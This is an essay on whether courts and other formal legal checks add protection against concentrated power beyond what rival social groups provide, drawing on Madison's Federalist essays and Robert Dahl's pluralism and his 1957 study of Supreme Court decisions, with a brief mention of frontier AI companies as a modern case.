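# Courts, Formal Checks and Competing Powers as Protection Against Concentrated Power

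## Legal checks and rival powers: what is being compared

Legal checks and rival powers both restrain people who hold power. Legal checks include constitutions, courts, vetoes and other rules that let one body block or punish the acts of another. Parties, churches, unions, firms and regions can act as rival powers because they have their own money, members or arms and can fight back when threatened. Most democracies have both kinds of restraint, so it is hard to tell how much protection each provides. This problem is at least as old as the US Constitution. The sharpest question is whether, where several independent powers already oppose one another, legal checks protect anyone those rivals would have left exposed.

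A *formal check* is a power, fixed in law or in an organisation's rules, to block, review or punish another actor's decision. Examples include a president's veto and a company board's right to dismiss the chief executive. The most studied formal check is *judicial review*, a court's power to set aside laws or official acts that conflict with the constitution or higher law. *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (Waldron, 2006) cites a November 2003 ruling by Massachusetts's highest court that the state's marriage licensing laws violated rights to due process and equal protection in the state constitution.

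A *social check* is restraint that comes from other groups' ability to resist using their own resources, regardless of the rules. A general strike against a decree is a social check even in a country that bans strikes. *Competing centres of power* are groups or organisations that have independent resources and reasons to oppose one another. *Pluralism* is a situation where many such centres exist and none controls the rest. The word also refers to the theory that this is what restrains power.

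In practice the two kinds of check depend on each other. Judges command no troops, so a ruling binds a ruler only if people with resources are prepared to back it. A formal check can also be held by someone who does not want to use it, as when a ruler has picked every judge on the court that reviews his decrees. As a rough test, a check is formal if repealing the legal rule would remove it, and social if it would remain.

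### Concentrated power

James Madison gave the classic statement of the danger in *Federalist 47* (1788), one of 85 essays that he, Alexander Hamilton and John Jay wrote to urge New York to ratify the US Constitution. He called the accumulation of legislative, executive and judicial power in the same hands "the very definition of tyranny", whether one person, a few or many held that power, and whether or not they were elected.

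In *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956; expanded edition 2013), the political scientist Robert Dahl found a hidden empirical claim in this definition, and he went on to argue that rival groups matter more than constitutional rules. In Dahl's reconstruction, tyranny is "every severe deprivation of a natural right", and the accumulation of powers leads to tyranny because it removes whatever would have deterred the people who hold them. This separates the harm from the condition that leads to it. Concentrated power is the condition in which one person, or a group acting together, can inflict severe harm on others and nobody else can prevent or reverse it.

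The holder of concentrated power may be a single ruler, a ruling coalition (the politicians and parties that together control the government), or a company. In the America of the 1780s, Madison worried more about a ruling coalition than a single ruler. In *The Federalist 48* (1788), he quotes Thomas Jefferson's complaint that all the powers of government in Virginia had ended up with the elected legislature, and that 173 despots would be as oppressive as one. *Judicial Review and Democratic Renewal* (2025), an essay on the US Supreme Court, argues that large technology companies have gained excessive control over the "information ecosystem" on which self-government depends, and treats that control as private power that needs a public check.

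The question now arises for *frontier AI developers*, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability, because a few of them control a technology that could give its owners, or a government allied with them, unusual power over everyone else. These companies compete hard with one another, but it is uncertain whether their rivalry restrains them or whether boards, laws, auditors and courts must stop abuses that rivalry would allow.

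### Madison's two remedies

Madison relied on both kinds of check. The social one appears in *Federalist 10* (1787), which defines a faction as a group of citizens, whether a majority or a minority, united by a passion or interest that conflicts with the rights of others or the lasting interests of the community. Madison thought the causes of faction could be removed only by abolishing liberty or giving every citizen the same opinions. He found neither acceptable, so he sought to control the effects instead. A minority faction can obstruct the administration, but everyone else can outvote it. A majority faction is worse because it can't be outvoted and can use its votes to oppress others.

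Madison's answer was to "extend the sphere" of the republic. A larger republic contains more parties and interests, he argued, so a majority is less likely to share a motive for violating other people's rights. Even if a majority does share one, its members will find it harder to discover their own strength and act together. Distrust also grows with the number of accomplices that a dishonest scheme needs. Madison conceded that a sect might take over the politics of one region, but he thought the variety of sects elsewhere would protect the national government. This mechanism doesn't rely on judges or vetoes, although creating the large republic requires a constitution.

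Essays 47 to 51 deal with the branches of government. Critics had objected that the proposed Constitution mixed powers that should have been separate. Madison replied in Essay 47 that liberty is compatible with each department having some control over the others, but not with one department exercising the *whole* power of another.

Federalist 48 makes the stronger claim that partial control is indispensable, because written boundaries, which Madison called "parchment barriers", are not enough by themselves. His evidence came from the states. Virginia's constitution declared the three departments separate, yet it left judges and executive officers dependent on the legislature for their pay, and some of them for their jobs. Pennsylvania's council of censors, whose duties included reporting breaches of the constitution, met in 1783 and 1784 and found that the legislature had committed many.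 Legislators had passed bills without first printing them for the public as the constitution required, violated the right to trial by jury, varied judges' salaries that were supposed to be fixed, and decided cases that belonged to the courts.

One response to such breaches is to appeal to the public. Jefferson had proposed that any two branches, each by a two-thirds vote, could summon a convention to correct violations of the constitution. Madison, in *The Federalist 49* (1788), agreed that this option should stay open for extraordinary occasions but rejected it as a routine safeguard. He argued that it would not protect a branch if the other two had combined against it. Legislators were also numerous and had friends and relations everywhere, so they would probably win the public argument and then fill the seats of the convention that was to judge them. Although Madison put much trust in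 society's divisions, he did not think that an aroused public was a dependable check on its own.

In *The Federalist 51* (1788), Madison proposed giving the officials in each branch "the necessary constitutional means, and personal motives" to resist the others. The means are formal checks, and the motives come from rivalry. The design works only if an official's ambition makes him want to use the legal power of his office. Dividing authority between the states and the national government adds what Madison called a "double security", because the two levels control each other and each is also divided internally.

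In the same essay, Madison describes two ways to protect a minority from an oppressive majority. One is a power in the state that does not depend on the majority, such as a hereditary ruler. The other is a society with so many separate interests that an unjust majority seldom forms. Madison preferred the second, but he added that where a society has fewer interests, the "stability and independence of some member of the government" must increase in proportion. He therefore treated an independent institution and a divided society as substitutes.

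The legal scholar Daryl Levinson generalises this in *Rights and Votes* (2012). A vulnerable group can have *rights*, which rule out certain decisions, or *votes*, by which Levinson means any arrangement that lets the group influence decisions, from the ballot to the separation of powers to informal bargaining among interest groups. His "votes" include some formal checks and some social ones. He finds that people also choose between the two outside constitutional law, in international bodies, labour relations and corporations. He also points out that rights and votes can complement each other, since a group may need political power to get its rights enforced and rights such as free speech to make its votes effective.

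### Four claims about a formal check

The claim that courts matter can mean at least four things. A formal check might be *necessary*, so that without it abuses succeed however many rival powers there are. It might be *sufficient*, preventing abuses even where rival powers are weak. It might give *additional protection* by stopping some abuses that rival powers alone would not have stopped. And it might *do harm*, by giving legal approval to an abuse or by persuading people who would have resisted that they can leave the matter to the judges.

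These claims need separate evidence. A second lock on a door can be worth having even if it is neither necessary nor sufficient to keep burglars out.

The central proposition that Dahl attributes to Madison is that any individual or group "unrestrained by external checks" will tyrannize over others. This shows at most that people need some check, and it leaves open whether legal checks are necessary. Dahl defines an external check as any reward or penalty that comes from a source other than the person himself, so fear of a riot or of losing customers counts.

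Madison attacked the claim that legal checks are sufficient. In a letter to Jefferson of October 1788, which Levinson (2011) quotes in *Parchment and Politics*, he predicted that if a rebellion alarmed both the people and the government into suspending habeas corpus (a prisoner's right to have a court examine the detention), "no written prohibitions on earth would prevent the measure". Adding a court to the written rule does not obviously help. As Levinson argues, it only raises the question of why people with money and guns would obey judges who have neither. He concludes that a working constitution must be in some sense *self-enforcing*, meaning that powerful actors obey it because obeying serves them, with no outside force to compel them. This is a serious objection to treating courts as a fail-safe. It doesn't show that courts add nothing, because a court may change what is in rulers'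 interests even if they obey it only when it suits them.

The claim of harm also goes back to the founding. As the Jack Miller Center's guide to *The Federalist* recounts, Hamilton argued in Federalist 84 that a bill of rights was unnecessary and even dangerous. He worried that listing exceptions to powers the government had never received would give officials a pretext for claiming those powers. Madison called a power independent of society a "precarious" security, since it might side with an unjust majority or turn against both parties. He was writing about hereditary and self-appointed authorities, but judges with life tenure partly resemble them, and Madison himself expected permanent tenure to end judges' sense of dependence on whoever had appointed them.

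A court can also do harm more directly, by striking down a law that would have restrained someone powerful. *Judicial Review and Democratic Renewal* argues that the US Supreme Court's campaign-finance rulings did this and helped concentrate political power in the hands of wealthy individuals. The essay calls for the justices to change their doctrine so that Congress can regulate, not for the country to do without the Court.

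### How much a court adds: an illustration

The most disputed claim is that courts add to the protection rival groups already provide. Suppose powerful people attempt 100 abuses, of which rival groups alone would stop 80 and a court alone would stop 50. These figures don't determine how many the two would stop together, because that depends on how many of the same abuses both would stop.

| Pattern | Both would stop | Only the court would stop | Total stopped |
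|---|---|---|---|
| The court's success is independent of the rivals' | 40 | 10 | 90 |
| The court succeeds only where rivals also would | 50 | 0 | 80 |
| The court covers every case that rivals miss | 30 | 20 | 100 |

If rivals stop a share *r* of abuses and the court stops a share *q* of the remainder, total protection is *r* + (1 − *r*)*q*, of which the court adds (1 − *r*)*q*. With *r* at 0.8, the three rows correspond to *q* = 0.5, 0 and 1. The court's overall record is 50 out of 100 in every row, so counting its victories does not distinguish the rows. Estimating *q* requires looking at the cases in which the rivals failed, or would have failed.

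The dispute over formal checks is largely about which of these patterns holds. If judges need powerful allies to get a ruling obeyed, they will tend to win where strong rivals already oppose the abuse, as in the middle row. The bottom row becomes more plausible when no rival has much reason to defend the victims. Levinson notes that votes may be worth little to individuals and very small minorities, whereas a right offers a guarantee, if only on a narrow range of issues.

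Real cases are more complicated than this arithmetic. A ruler who expects to lose in court may never attempt an abuse, and a count of attempted abuses misses this deterrent effect. The two checks can also change each other's strength. Suppose that citizens who trust the court become less vigilant, and the rivals stop 60 of 100 abuses instead of 80. An independent court that stops half of the rest brings the total back to 80, the same number the rivals stopped alone. If citizens become any less vigilant, people are less safe than they were without the court. A court could also strengthen the rivals. If a ruling helps scattered opponents act together, and they stop 90 abuses instead of 80, the court has prevented ten abuses even if no ruler ever obeys it.

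## Dahl's argument that rival groups matter more than constitutional rules

Robert Dahl (1915–2014), who taught political science at Yale, wrote *A Preface to Democratic Theory* partly to test the logic of Madison's case for dividing government power. Dahl admitted this was a little unfair to Madison, a working politician in the middle of a campaign. Where Madison left an assumption unstated, Dahl supplied the one that made the reasoning most coherent.

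The handbook chapter *Robert Dahl, A Preface to Democratic Theory* calls it ironic that Dahl rejects Madison's system but shares its aim of keeping anyone from holding unchecked power. Madison had himself counted on a divided society in Federalist 10, but Dahl thinks Madison and the Americans who followed him relied too much on the branches of government.

### Madison's argument, step by step

In Dahl's reconstruction, Madison argues that people will tyrannize others unless external checks restrain them, and that putting all government power in the same hands removes those checks. To avoid tyranny, a republic must therefore prevent that concentration of power, and Madison added that it must also control factions.

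The opening premise is a claim about how people behave, so only experience can support it. Dahl finds two kinds of evidence in Madison: historical examples, some from Greece and Rome, and a view common among the founders that people pursue their desires as far as they can, including the desire for power over others. Neither shows that unchecked people *will* tyrannize. The examples of tyrants leave out rulers who could have abused their power and didn't, and conscience may often restrain people who want power.

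Madison's terms are also unclear. His generation agreed on natural rights only in the abstract and had no clear test of when a deprivation was severe enough to count as tyranny. Dahl thought they would at least have counted any curtailment of a right without the person's consent as severe. Taken literally, this makes every government tyrannical, because somebody objects to every tax. But if the majority decides which rights count, it can always deny that it is tyrannical. Madison's theory needs a standard between these two, and Dahl could not find one in it.

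The premise about accumulated power looks weakest, because external checks in Dahl's broad sense include losing an election or facing a strike. Britain's cabinet sits in Parliament and normally controls it, and no court can strike down an Act of Parliament, yet British leaders still face voters, an opposition party and organised interests. So a government can combine formal powers without escaping every external check. Madison could define tyranny as the accumulation itself, as he does in Federalist 47. Separating powers would then prevent tyranny by definition, but whether separation makes people safer would remain an open question.

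Dahl also noticed that the founders feared majorities much more than minorities. A rule that lets a minority block a majority can protect oppressors as well as victims. Democracy Paradox's *Robert A. Dahl* (2019), a review of the book, concludes that the minorities a political system protects are too often the rich and powerful. Slaveholders, for example, were a minority. In the 1840s the House of Representatives twice voted to bar slavery from land taken from Mexico, but the Senate, where slave states had as many seats as free ones, blocked the ban.

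Dahl concluded that constitutional checks are not sufficient to prevent tyranny. Wikisum's *Dahl*, a set of graduate students' notes on the book, quotes him as writing that without certain social prerequisites, "no constitutional arrangements can produce a non-tyrannical republic". He also doubted that a society with strong social checks needs all the checks in the American system, which is a much weaker claim than saying that it needs none.

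### Minorities rule

Dahl's positive account starts from countries as they are. He and the economist Charles Lindblom had revived an old word, *polyarchy*, in 1953, as Dahl recounts in *Polyarchy, Pluralism, and Scale* (1984). They wanted to separate democracy as an ideal from the real political systems that people call democracies. In the *Preface* Dahl listed eight conditions and counted a system as a polyarchy if it scored at least 0.5 on each, a scale that he later dismissed as "pseudo-quantitative scholasticism". By 1984 he preferred a list of seven institutions:

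- nearly universal suffrage
- an equally wide right to run for office
- fair elections
- free expression
- sources of information outside government control
- freedom to form independent organisations, above all opposition parties
- a government that responds to voters.

He counted about 40 such countries out of some 160.

Dahl argued that majorities do not really rule in a polyarchy. In an election with 100 voters, a candidate might promise a farm subsidy, a dam and a tariff, each supported by a different 20 voters. If those voters care more about their own project than about the other two, the candidate wins by 60 to 40, although 80 voters oppose each promise. The winning majority is made up of three minorities with no common purpose and cannot act as one body, so Dahl thought that fears of a tyrannical majority were largely misplaced.

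However, elections and continuous political competition increase the number and variety of minorities that leaders must take into account. Richard Krouse's study of Dahl's changing views, *Polyarchy & Participation* (1982), calls the result a system of "minorities rule". Under polyarchy, many minorities govern, rather than one as in a dictatorship.

Policy comes out of bargaining among these groups. They hold different resources, such as money, members, votes or expertise, and a group that is strong on one issue may be weak on another. In *Who Governs?* (1961), a study of New Haven, Connecticut, Dahl found that different coalitions shaped different decisions and that no single elite ran the city. David Truman, another pluralist, had argued in 1951 that most people belong to several groups at once, which makes it hard for any one group to demand total loyalty. Leaders are restrained by their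 need for support, so the restraint protects only groups whose support they need. A mayor who needs dockers, shopkeepers and churchgoers to stay in office can't easily rob any of them.

Bargaining works only within limits that people already accept. Dahl thought that agreement on values ruled out most policies before any politician proposed them, and that leaders who strayed outside the agreement would probably lose the next election. He held that people must agree on the rules of procedure, the range of policy options and the proper scope of politics. He did not expect democratic procedures to hold a country together if opinion split into two hostile camps of similar size, as it did in the United States before the Civil War.

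As Krouse points out, Dahl did not think everyone supported these norms equally. The evidence he relied on suggested that support was strongest among the politically active, and that poorer citizens were less active and more authoritarian. He therefore worried that a surge in participation might weaken polyarchy. His view implies that the public's protection depends partly on an active minority's commitment to these norms and partly on other citizens' apathy.

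The evidence for a wide consensus was thin. In 1970, the sociologist Michael Mann reviewed research from the late 1950s and early 1960s and found that middle-class people in Britain and the United States agreed on values more consistently than working-class people did. The explanation also has a gap. Von der Muhll (1977), in *Robert A. Dahl and the Study of Contemporary Democracy*, sees a danger of circularity in Dahl's account of New Haven and asks why political elites gain more from affirming democratic values than from attacking them. If the reason is that voters punish elites who attack those values, elite norms cannot also make up for voters' indifference.

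### The role left to constitutional rules

Dahl thought constitutional rules still mattered because they help decide which groups enter the political contest with an advantage and which with a handicap. People fight over them bitterly for that reason. Each US state, for example, elects two senators, though at the 2020 census Wyoming had about 577,000 residents and California about 39.5 million.

But Dahl called constitutional rules trivial compared with social conditions as an explanation of why democracy succeeds. He found it more plausible that the American constitution had survived because the society was already democratic than that the country had stayed democratic because of its constitution, which is what Americans tend to think.

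Dahl particularly doubted that constitutions can protect a minority that cares intensely from a majority that hardly cares. According to Wikisum, he held that neither judicial review nor equal representation in the Senate solves this problem, and that no procedural rule could. His doubt is understandable, because the Senate gives extra weight to people in small states whether or not they feel strongly about an issue, and a veto that an intense minority can use is also available to a lukewarm one. Still, a defender of courts need not claim that judges measure how strongly people feel. The right to a fair trial, for example, is meant to protect an unpopular defendant regardless of how strongly he feels about being prosecuted.

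Dahl's claim that constitutional rules are trivial is hard to reconcile with his claim that they distribute advantages. A law that lets workers form unions, or one that takes the vote from a tenth of the population, changes how strong rival groups are and therefore how far they can restrain anyone. Perhaps Dahl meant only that rules can't create a balance of social power from nothing. That is plausible, but rules could still preserve or wreck a balance that already exists.

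Von der Muhll identifies a related omission. In 1953 Dahl and Lindblom described four ways in which people control one another: prices, hierarchy, polyarchy and bargaining. They left out control by appeal to standards that people already accept, which much judicial decision-making relies on. Dahl generally discounted this kind of control, although agreement on norms is central to his theory. If shared norms restrain leaders, a body that publicly states those norms and applies them to particular leaders might restrain them too. Dahl's 1957 study of the Supreme Court's record is his main evidence that such a body seldom does so in practice.

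### Groups without resources

In *The Semisovereign People* (1960), the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider argued that organised pressure groups mainly represent business and the better-off, and that most people have no real way to take part in the system. Bargaining among minorities does little to help people whose own minority is left out of it.

Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz took the point further in 1962. Pluralists studied power by looking at who won when groups fought over a decision. Bachrach and Baratz argued that a powerful group may also keep an issue from ever reaching a decision, for instance by supporting customs and procedures that confine politics to questions that don't threaten it. A researcher who counts wins and losses would find open competition in a town where nobody dares to raise the most important grievance.

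The usual answer is that critics can always imagine one more suppressed issue, a threat of infinite regress that Von der Muhll takes seriously. He adds that Dahl's method does detect alternatives that are suppressed after they have entered politics. The regress argument works against open-ended speculation, but not where the barrier is visible, as when officials turn people away from the polls.

The American South had such barriers for most of the period from the 1890s to the 1960s. The Democratic Party ruled the region with little opposition, while poll taxes, literacy tests and violence kept most Black citizens from voting. The country had two national parties, churches and newspapers independent of the government, and later strong unions. But for decades, few of these competing centres of power saw much to gain from defending people who could not vote.

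Dahl claimed in the *Preface* that any "active and legitimate group" could probably make itself heard at some stage of a decision. He conceded that Black southerners had not been active in this sense until recently, which had left them relatively defenceless. He thought American Communists in the 1950s were in a similar position because most active citizens did not regard them as legitimate. These qualifications make the claim more accurate but considerably weaker. If only active groups are safe, an oppressor can remove a group's protection by silencing it, and white officials had worked hard to keep Black citizens inactive.

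The case also gives formal checks only partial support. The Fifteenth Amendment had prohibited racial discrimination in voting since 1870, but southern officials evaded it for generations, as one would expect from Dahl's remark about social prerequisites. Change came after Black southerners had built a mass movement and won allies elsewhere. The movement still needed legal authority, which the Voting Rights Act of 1965 provided by empowering federal officials to register voters where local officials refused.

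### Rivals that cooperate

A second danger is that the rivals make deals at everyone else's expense. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith encountered this problem in *American Capitalism* (1952), which applies an idea much like Dahl's to markets. Economists had traditionally expected competing sellers to restrain one another. Galbraith thought that this restraint had weakened in industries with a few large firms, but that the firms' customers and suppliers, including workers, had begun to restrain them. Big retailers forced down manufacturers' prices, and unions bargained with steel companies. He called this *countervailing power*, and argued that it tends to appear because a firm's large profits give its suppliers, customers and workers a reason to organise and take a share.

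Galbraith's opponents are buyers and sellers in a particular market, whereas Dahl's groups compete for influence over government on many issues. Galbraith also gave law a larger role than Dahl did. Some groups, such as farm labourers, were too weak to organise without help, and he regarded supporting countervailing power as a major task of government. American laws already did this by protecting unions and supporting farm prices.

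He also saw that the mechanism would fail when demand is high, because a company can then grant its union's wage claim and pass the cost on to customers. The union and the company both gain at the customers' expense. The economist George Stigler objected in 1954 that even in ordinary times, a powerful buyer might share a powerful seller's profits without passing any of the saving on to the public.

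Politics has similar arrangements, such as the American "iron triangles" that Dahl mentions, in which a congressional committee, a government agency and an interest group settle policy in their field largely out of public view. In Norway, the cabinet bargained with national organisations of labour, business and farmers. The political scientist Stein Rokkan described the cabinet as only one of four parties at the table. Dahl thought this system had great advantages, but he worried that voters could lose control of decisions they had never agreed to hand over. A parliament that delegates a task to an agency can in principle take it back, but it cannot do the same with decisions made by bargaining among organisations it cannot control. Dahl called this the "alienation" of authority.

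A pluralist can reply that a bad bargain creates new opponents and that overlapping membership divides the organisations that made it. This reply is weaker when the losses are spread thinly. Suppose a deal gives ten organisations $10 million each and costs 50 million people $2 each. The organisations have a strong reason to defend the deal, but hardly anyone would attend a meeting to oppose it over a $2 loss.

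Formal checks do not automatically solve the problem. The committee in an iron triangle belongs to a branch that Madison expected to resist the executive, but it has joined the coalition. A right to see documents or to sue may work better in such cases, because one determined objector can use it without mobilising the other 50 million.

### When one group pulls ahead

Rivalry restrains the strongest group only while the others can stop it. Suppose three groups hold 40, 35 and 25 per cent of a country's resources. Any two can outweigh the third. If the largest grows to 55 per cent, the other two can no longer stop it even together, and it can use its lead to take more. They should have combined when it reached 45, but each had a reason to leave the resistance to the other, or to join the likely winner on good terms.

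Democracy Paradox raises a political version of the problem for Dahl by asking why a majority would not change the rules of participation to entrench itself. In the *Preface*, Dahl relies mainly on consensus about democratic norms to prevent this, so his theory is least secure when that consensus fails. His later work shows how much depends on the survival of rival groups. He observes that authoritarian leaders who seize power suppress independent political organisations among their first acts, as they did in Chile and Uruguay in 1973. Those organisations had been real centres of power, but this did not save them from opponents who controlled the army.

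Dahl was also impressed by how quickly such organisations return. They reappeared in Italy, Austria, Germany and Japan after the Second World War, in Czechoslovakia in 1968, in Poland with the rise of Solidarity, and in Argentina after the Falklands War. These examples show that societies can recover their plurality once coercion eases, but they are poor evidence that plurality prevents coercion. Foreign armies had defeated the wartime regimes, and the recovery in Czechoslovakia ended within months when Soviet-led forces invaded.

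Something therefore has to preserve the balance, and in 1984 Dahl gave law a larger part in this than his earlier argument suggests. The institutions of polyarchy include the freedom to form opposition groups, and he held that this freedom exists in a realistic sense only if people can enforce it in court. Legal rights then make it possible to organise, and organised groups make those rights harder to take away. This makes it difficult to treat pluralism as a protection that exists before the law and independently of it, though it does not establish that courts can protect these rights once one side controls most of the force.

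### Dahl's later pluralism

From about 1970 Dahl became more troubled by the power of the groups. Krouse thinks this broke more sharply with the *Preface* than Dahl admitted. In *After the Revolution?* (1970) Dahl treated the large corporation as a kind of government, a "Corporate Leviathan", whose private rulers exercise public authority. He argued that everyone affected by a government's decisions has at least an initial claim to take part in them, and he applied this principle to firms.

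One way to honour that claim would be to give the affected interests seats on the board. Krouse notes that this amounts to polyarchy inside the company. Dahl rejected it because it would replace one remote authority with another and leave workers as powerless as before. He preferred that workers govern their own firms. By then he evidently no longer thought that a balance of organised interests always gave enough protection to the people beneath them.

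Dahl also revised his textbook on American government. According to Von der Muhll, the new edition dropped "pluralist democracy" from the title and gave more attention to how far the country fell short of its ideals, for example in its great inequalities of wealth and its racial discrimination.

Dahl states his revised position most directly in *Dilemmas of Pluralist Democracy* (1982), where he argues that independent organisations are desirable, and unavoidable in a large democracy, but that they can do harm and need control. The dilemma is how much autonomy to leave them. Democracy Paradox's *Pluralism and its Complications for Democracy* (2022) explains that such organisations give dissenters a place to gather outside the state, but that being outside the state also puts them beyond democratic accountability. Dahl favoured a decentralised democratic socialism, though he expected many of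 the same conflicts to continue under it.

In the 1984 lecture Dahl described several of the harms. Unequal access to organisations can preserve unjust inequalities among citizens. Membership can strengthen a person's narrow interests at the expense of wider loyalties. Well-organised minorities can fill the public agenda with quick benefits for themselves while larger, unorganised groups wait for reforms that would help them more. Dahl ended by adapting Rokkan's phrase to say that votes count, "but often organizational resources decide".

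In 1977, Lindblom argued that business differs from other interest groups because officials have to look after it even when nobody lobbies them. Investment and jobs depend on companies' decisions, and a recession can bring down a government. Dahl's *A Preface to Economic Democracy* (1985) argued that corporate capitalism produces inequalities of wealth, status and information so large that they seriously violate political equality. Company owners and managers can turn economic resources into political influence, so a group's weakness on one issue is less likely to be offset by strength on another.

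Dahl continued to believe that how well power is restrained depends on how resources are distributed in society, but he lost confidence that competition would keep that distribution tolerable. His remedies now relied on law to change who controls firms, and he described legal rights as one of the limits on what powerful organisations can do. He also doubted that any government in a polyarchy could effectively enforce a ban on the autonomy of many important organisations, so the law would have to restrain groups that were already strong enough to resist it.

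## Dahl's test of the Supreme Court as a protector of minorities

In *Decision-Making in a Democracy* (1957), Dahl tested a popular defence of judicial review, that the Supreme Court protects minorities from tyrannical majorities. If it does, there should be cases in which a national majority wanted an oppressive policy, the Court struck it down, and the majority failed to restore it. Dahl looked for such cases among all the federal laws that the Court had held unconstitutional, 86 provisions in 78 cases over 167 years.

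Dahl treated the Court as a political body as well as a legal one. Its cases often depend on vague constitutional phrases such as "due process of law", with precedents on both sides and experts who disagree about the consequences of a ruling. Justices have to settle such cases partly by their own views of good policy. Dahl therefore asked which groups gain and lose from their decisions, as he would have about any other group of politicians.

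### A stand-in for the majority

A ruling can favour a majority over a minority, a minority over a majority, or one minority over another while everyone else is indifferent. A country with a representative legislature doesn't need a special court to help majorities win. The popular defence therefore depends on rulings that favoured a minority over a majority.

Dahl had no direct way to identify these rulings. Opinion polls were a recent invention. Elections, as he had argued in the *Preface*, are poor evidence of what people think about a particular law, and only about 40 to 60 per cent of American adults voted in them. He instead used the *lawmaking majority*, meaning the majorities voting in both houses of Congress, together with the president. Existing polls suggested that Congress did not differ much from people who had an opinion, and Dahl accepted the substitute "on these somewhat uncertain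 grounds".

The lawmaking majority is a poor measure of what the whole population wanted. Black southerners counted when Congress allotted seats to the states, but for decades most of them could not vote. The lawmaking majority may still be a better measure of who holds power than public opinion is, because the people who control Congress and the presidency are the ones who can use federal law to oppress others, whether or not most citizens agree with them.

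### Why appointments should keep the Court in line

Dahl expected to find few successful defences of minorities because of how justices get their jobs. Presidents nominate them and the Senate confirms them, and neither is likely to support someone hostile to its policies. A new justice had joined the Court every 22 months on average, so a president could expect to make about two appointments in a four-year term. If those didn't tip a closely divided Court, a second term almost certainly would. The justices' views would therefore never differ for long from the lawmaking majority's.

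In 1935 and 1936 the Court struck down important parts of the New Deal, the programme of relief and economic regulation that Franklin Roosevelt began in 1933. This looks like a counterexample, but Dahl attributed it to bad luck. Roosevelt waited four years for his first vacancy, and Dahl put the odds against a wait that long at four to one. By the end of his second term, Roosevelt had appointed five justices.

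The theory can be tested against the Court's record. If it is right, the Court should seldom block a policy that a determined lawmaking majority cares about. It should succeed more often against weak majorities, such as one that has already lost power or was never firmly united.

### The record of 38 early decisions

About half of the 78 decisions came more than four years after Congress had passed the law, when its original supporters might have lost power. Dahl concentrated on the 38 that came within four years, since the majority that had passed the law was probably still in power. He checked what Congress and the president did next, and sorted the laws by whether they were major or minor policy from the majority's point of view.

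| What followed the decision | Major policy | Minor policy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress and the president reversed the Court's policy | 17 | 2 | 19 |
| They did nothing | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Other | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Total | 23 | 15 | 38 |

On major policy, the elected branches eventually got their way in 17 of 23 cases, and Dahl counted none of the other six as a clear victory for the Court. One of the six concerned the National Recovery Administration, which had let industrial groups write binding codes of competition. The agency's authority was about to expire, and it had become an embarrassment to Roosevelt, who was relieved to be rid of the codes. Two concerned price controls under a law that lapsed three days after the Court ruled. In another, the Court exempted stock dividends from income tax, and a year later Congress taxed the actual income from the stock.

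In the remaining two, the Court struck down measures against people who had supported the Confederacy in the Civil War. Dahl explains these decisions by saying that the Radical Republican majority behind the measures was crumbling, and he dates its end to the election of 1876. But the Court let a pardoned Confederate senator practise law in the federal courts (*Ex parte Garland*) in January 1867, just after the Republicans had won more than two-thirds of both houses of Congress. The justices seem to have protected an unpopular minority from a strong majority, although that minority also had President Andrew Johnson on its side.

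Dahl's strongest figure depends on his split between major and minor policy. His classification is believable in most cases, since few presidents would fight over the pay of retired judges. Still, he classified as minor all 12 laws that Congress gave up on, and if Congress's later indifference influenced how he classified a law, his method partly produced the result. Funston (1975), in *The Supreme Court and Critical Elections*, reworked Dahl's data without the split. On that count, the elected branches reversed 19 of the 38 decisions, or half. Bachrach and Baratz, already critics of Dahl's pluralism, had persuaded Funston that Dahl's attempts elsewhere to separate important issues from unimportant ones were "definitional sleight of hand".

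The New Deal alone accounts for 12 of the 38 decisions and seven of the 17 reversals on major policy.

### Child labour, 1916 to 1941

Outside the New Deal, Congress overcame four of the Court's decisions on major policy in less than a year. Another six, two on each of three policies, took a long struggle to overcome. After the Court first ruled against compensation for injured harbour workers in 1920, Congress needed three attempts and 12 years to secure it. A federal income tax was delayed for 18 years, until the states ratified the Sixteenth Amendment in 1913.

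The longest delay concerned child labour. In 1916, under President Woodrow Wilson, Congress barred from interstate trade the products of factories that employed children under 14. The Court struck down the law in 1918 by five to four. One of the five was James McReynolds, whom Wilson had appointed. Congress then taxed employers who used child labour, and the Court struck down the tax in 1922. In 1924 Congress proposed a constitutional amendment, but too few state legislatures ratified it.

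Congress passed a new ban in 1938, and the Court upheld it in February 1941, 25 years after Congress passed the first one. McReynolds sat on the Court throughout that period until he left on 31 January 1941, three days before the decision, according to the Supreme Court Historical Society's list of justices' dates of service, *Supreme Court Nominations*.

Dahl's table counts this story as two reversals of the Court, the same as two decisions that Congress overcame within months. Yet a ten-year-old mill worker in 1918 was 33 by the time a federal ban survived in court. If the law had persecuted people instead of being a reform, a delay that long would have protected a generation. Dahl's finding that lawmaking majorities usually win in the end therefore doesn't show that a court's resistance is worthless to the people it shields in the meantime.

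The ban's other opponents were strong enough to stop the amendment in the states, which suggests that they could have strongly resisted the policy even without the Court. The case is therefore uncertain evidence of how much a court can do when no other powerful group supports it.

### Whose rights the Court protected

A defender of the Court could accept all this and reply that tyranny is rare in a country that mostly respects rights. Judicial review would then be justified even if the Court had protected minorities in only a few cases, as long as those cases involved something fundamental.

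Dahl looked for such rescues and found very few. In the long struggles, the Court had defended the use of child labour, freedom from income tax, and the employment of dockers without accident compensation. He then examined the 40 decisions that came more than four years after enactment, where the Court might have freed people from an old tyranny. The justices had never struck down a federal law under the First Amendment, which protects religion, speech, the press and assembly. Fewer than ten decisions had protected basic liberties under the Fourth to Seventh Amendments, which mostly concern searches and trials. In those cases the justices and the lawmakers had not disagreed much, and Dahl doubted that the decisions had changed the conditions of liberty "by more than a hair's breadth".

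He contrasted these with about 15 decisions in which the Court used constitutional rights to protect a privileged group at the expense of a weaker one. *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857) favoured slaveholders by denying Congress the power to keep slavery out of the western territories. Seven decisions favoured white people over Black people, including the *Civil Rights Cases* of 1883, in which the Court threw out a federal ban on racial discrimination in inns, theatres and public transport. Another seven favoured property holders over wage earners and other groups. One of these, in 1923, struck down a minimum wage for women in Washington, D.C.

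These decisions are the study's best evidence that a formal check can do harm. Congress had passed laws to help people with little power, and the judges struck them down. Dahl thought it futile to suppose that the Court could have acted very differently, because the basic distribution of privilege was at stake. That seems too fatalistic for the *Civil Rights Cases*. Congress had enacted the ban only eight years earlier, and Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented in favor of upholding it.

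Dahl's list also can't show how often the Court failed to act. He asked how many of the Court's interventions lasted, rather than how many abuses it stopped, and his list contains only laws that the justices struck down. It leaves out oppressive federal laws that survived in court, such as the wartime Sedition Act of 1918, under which people went to prison for criticising the government.

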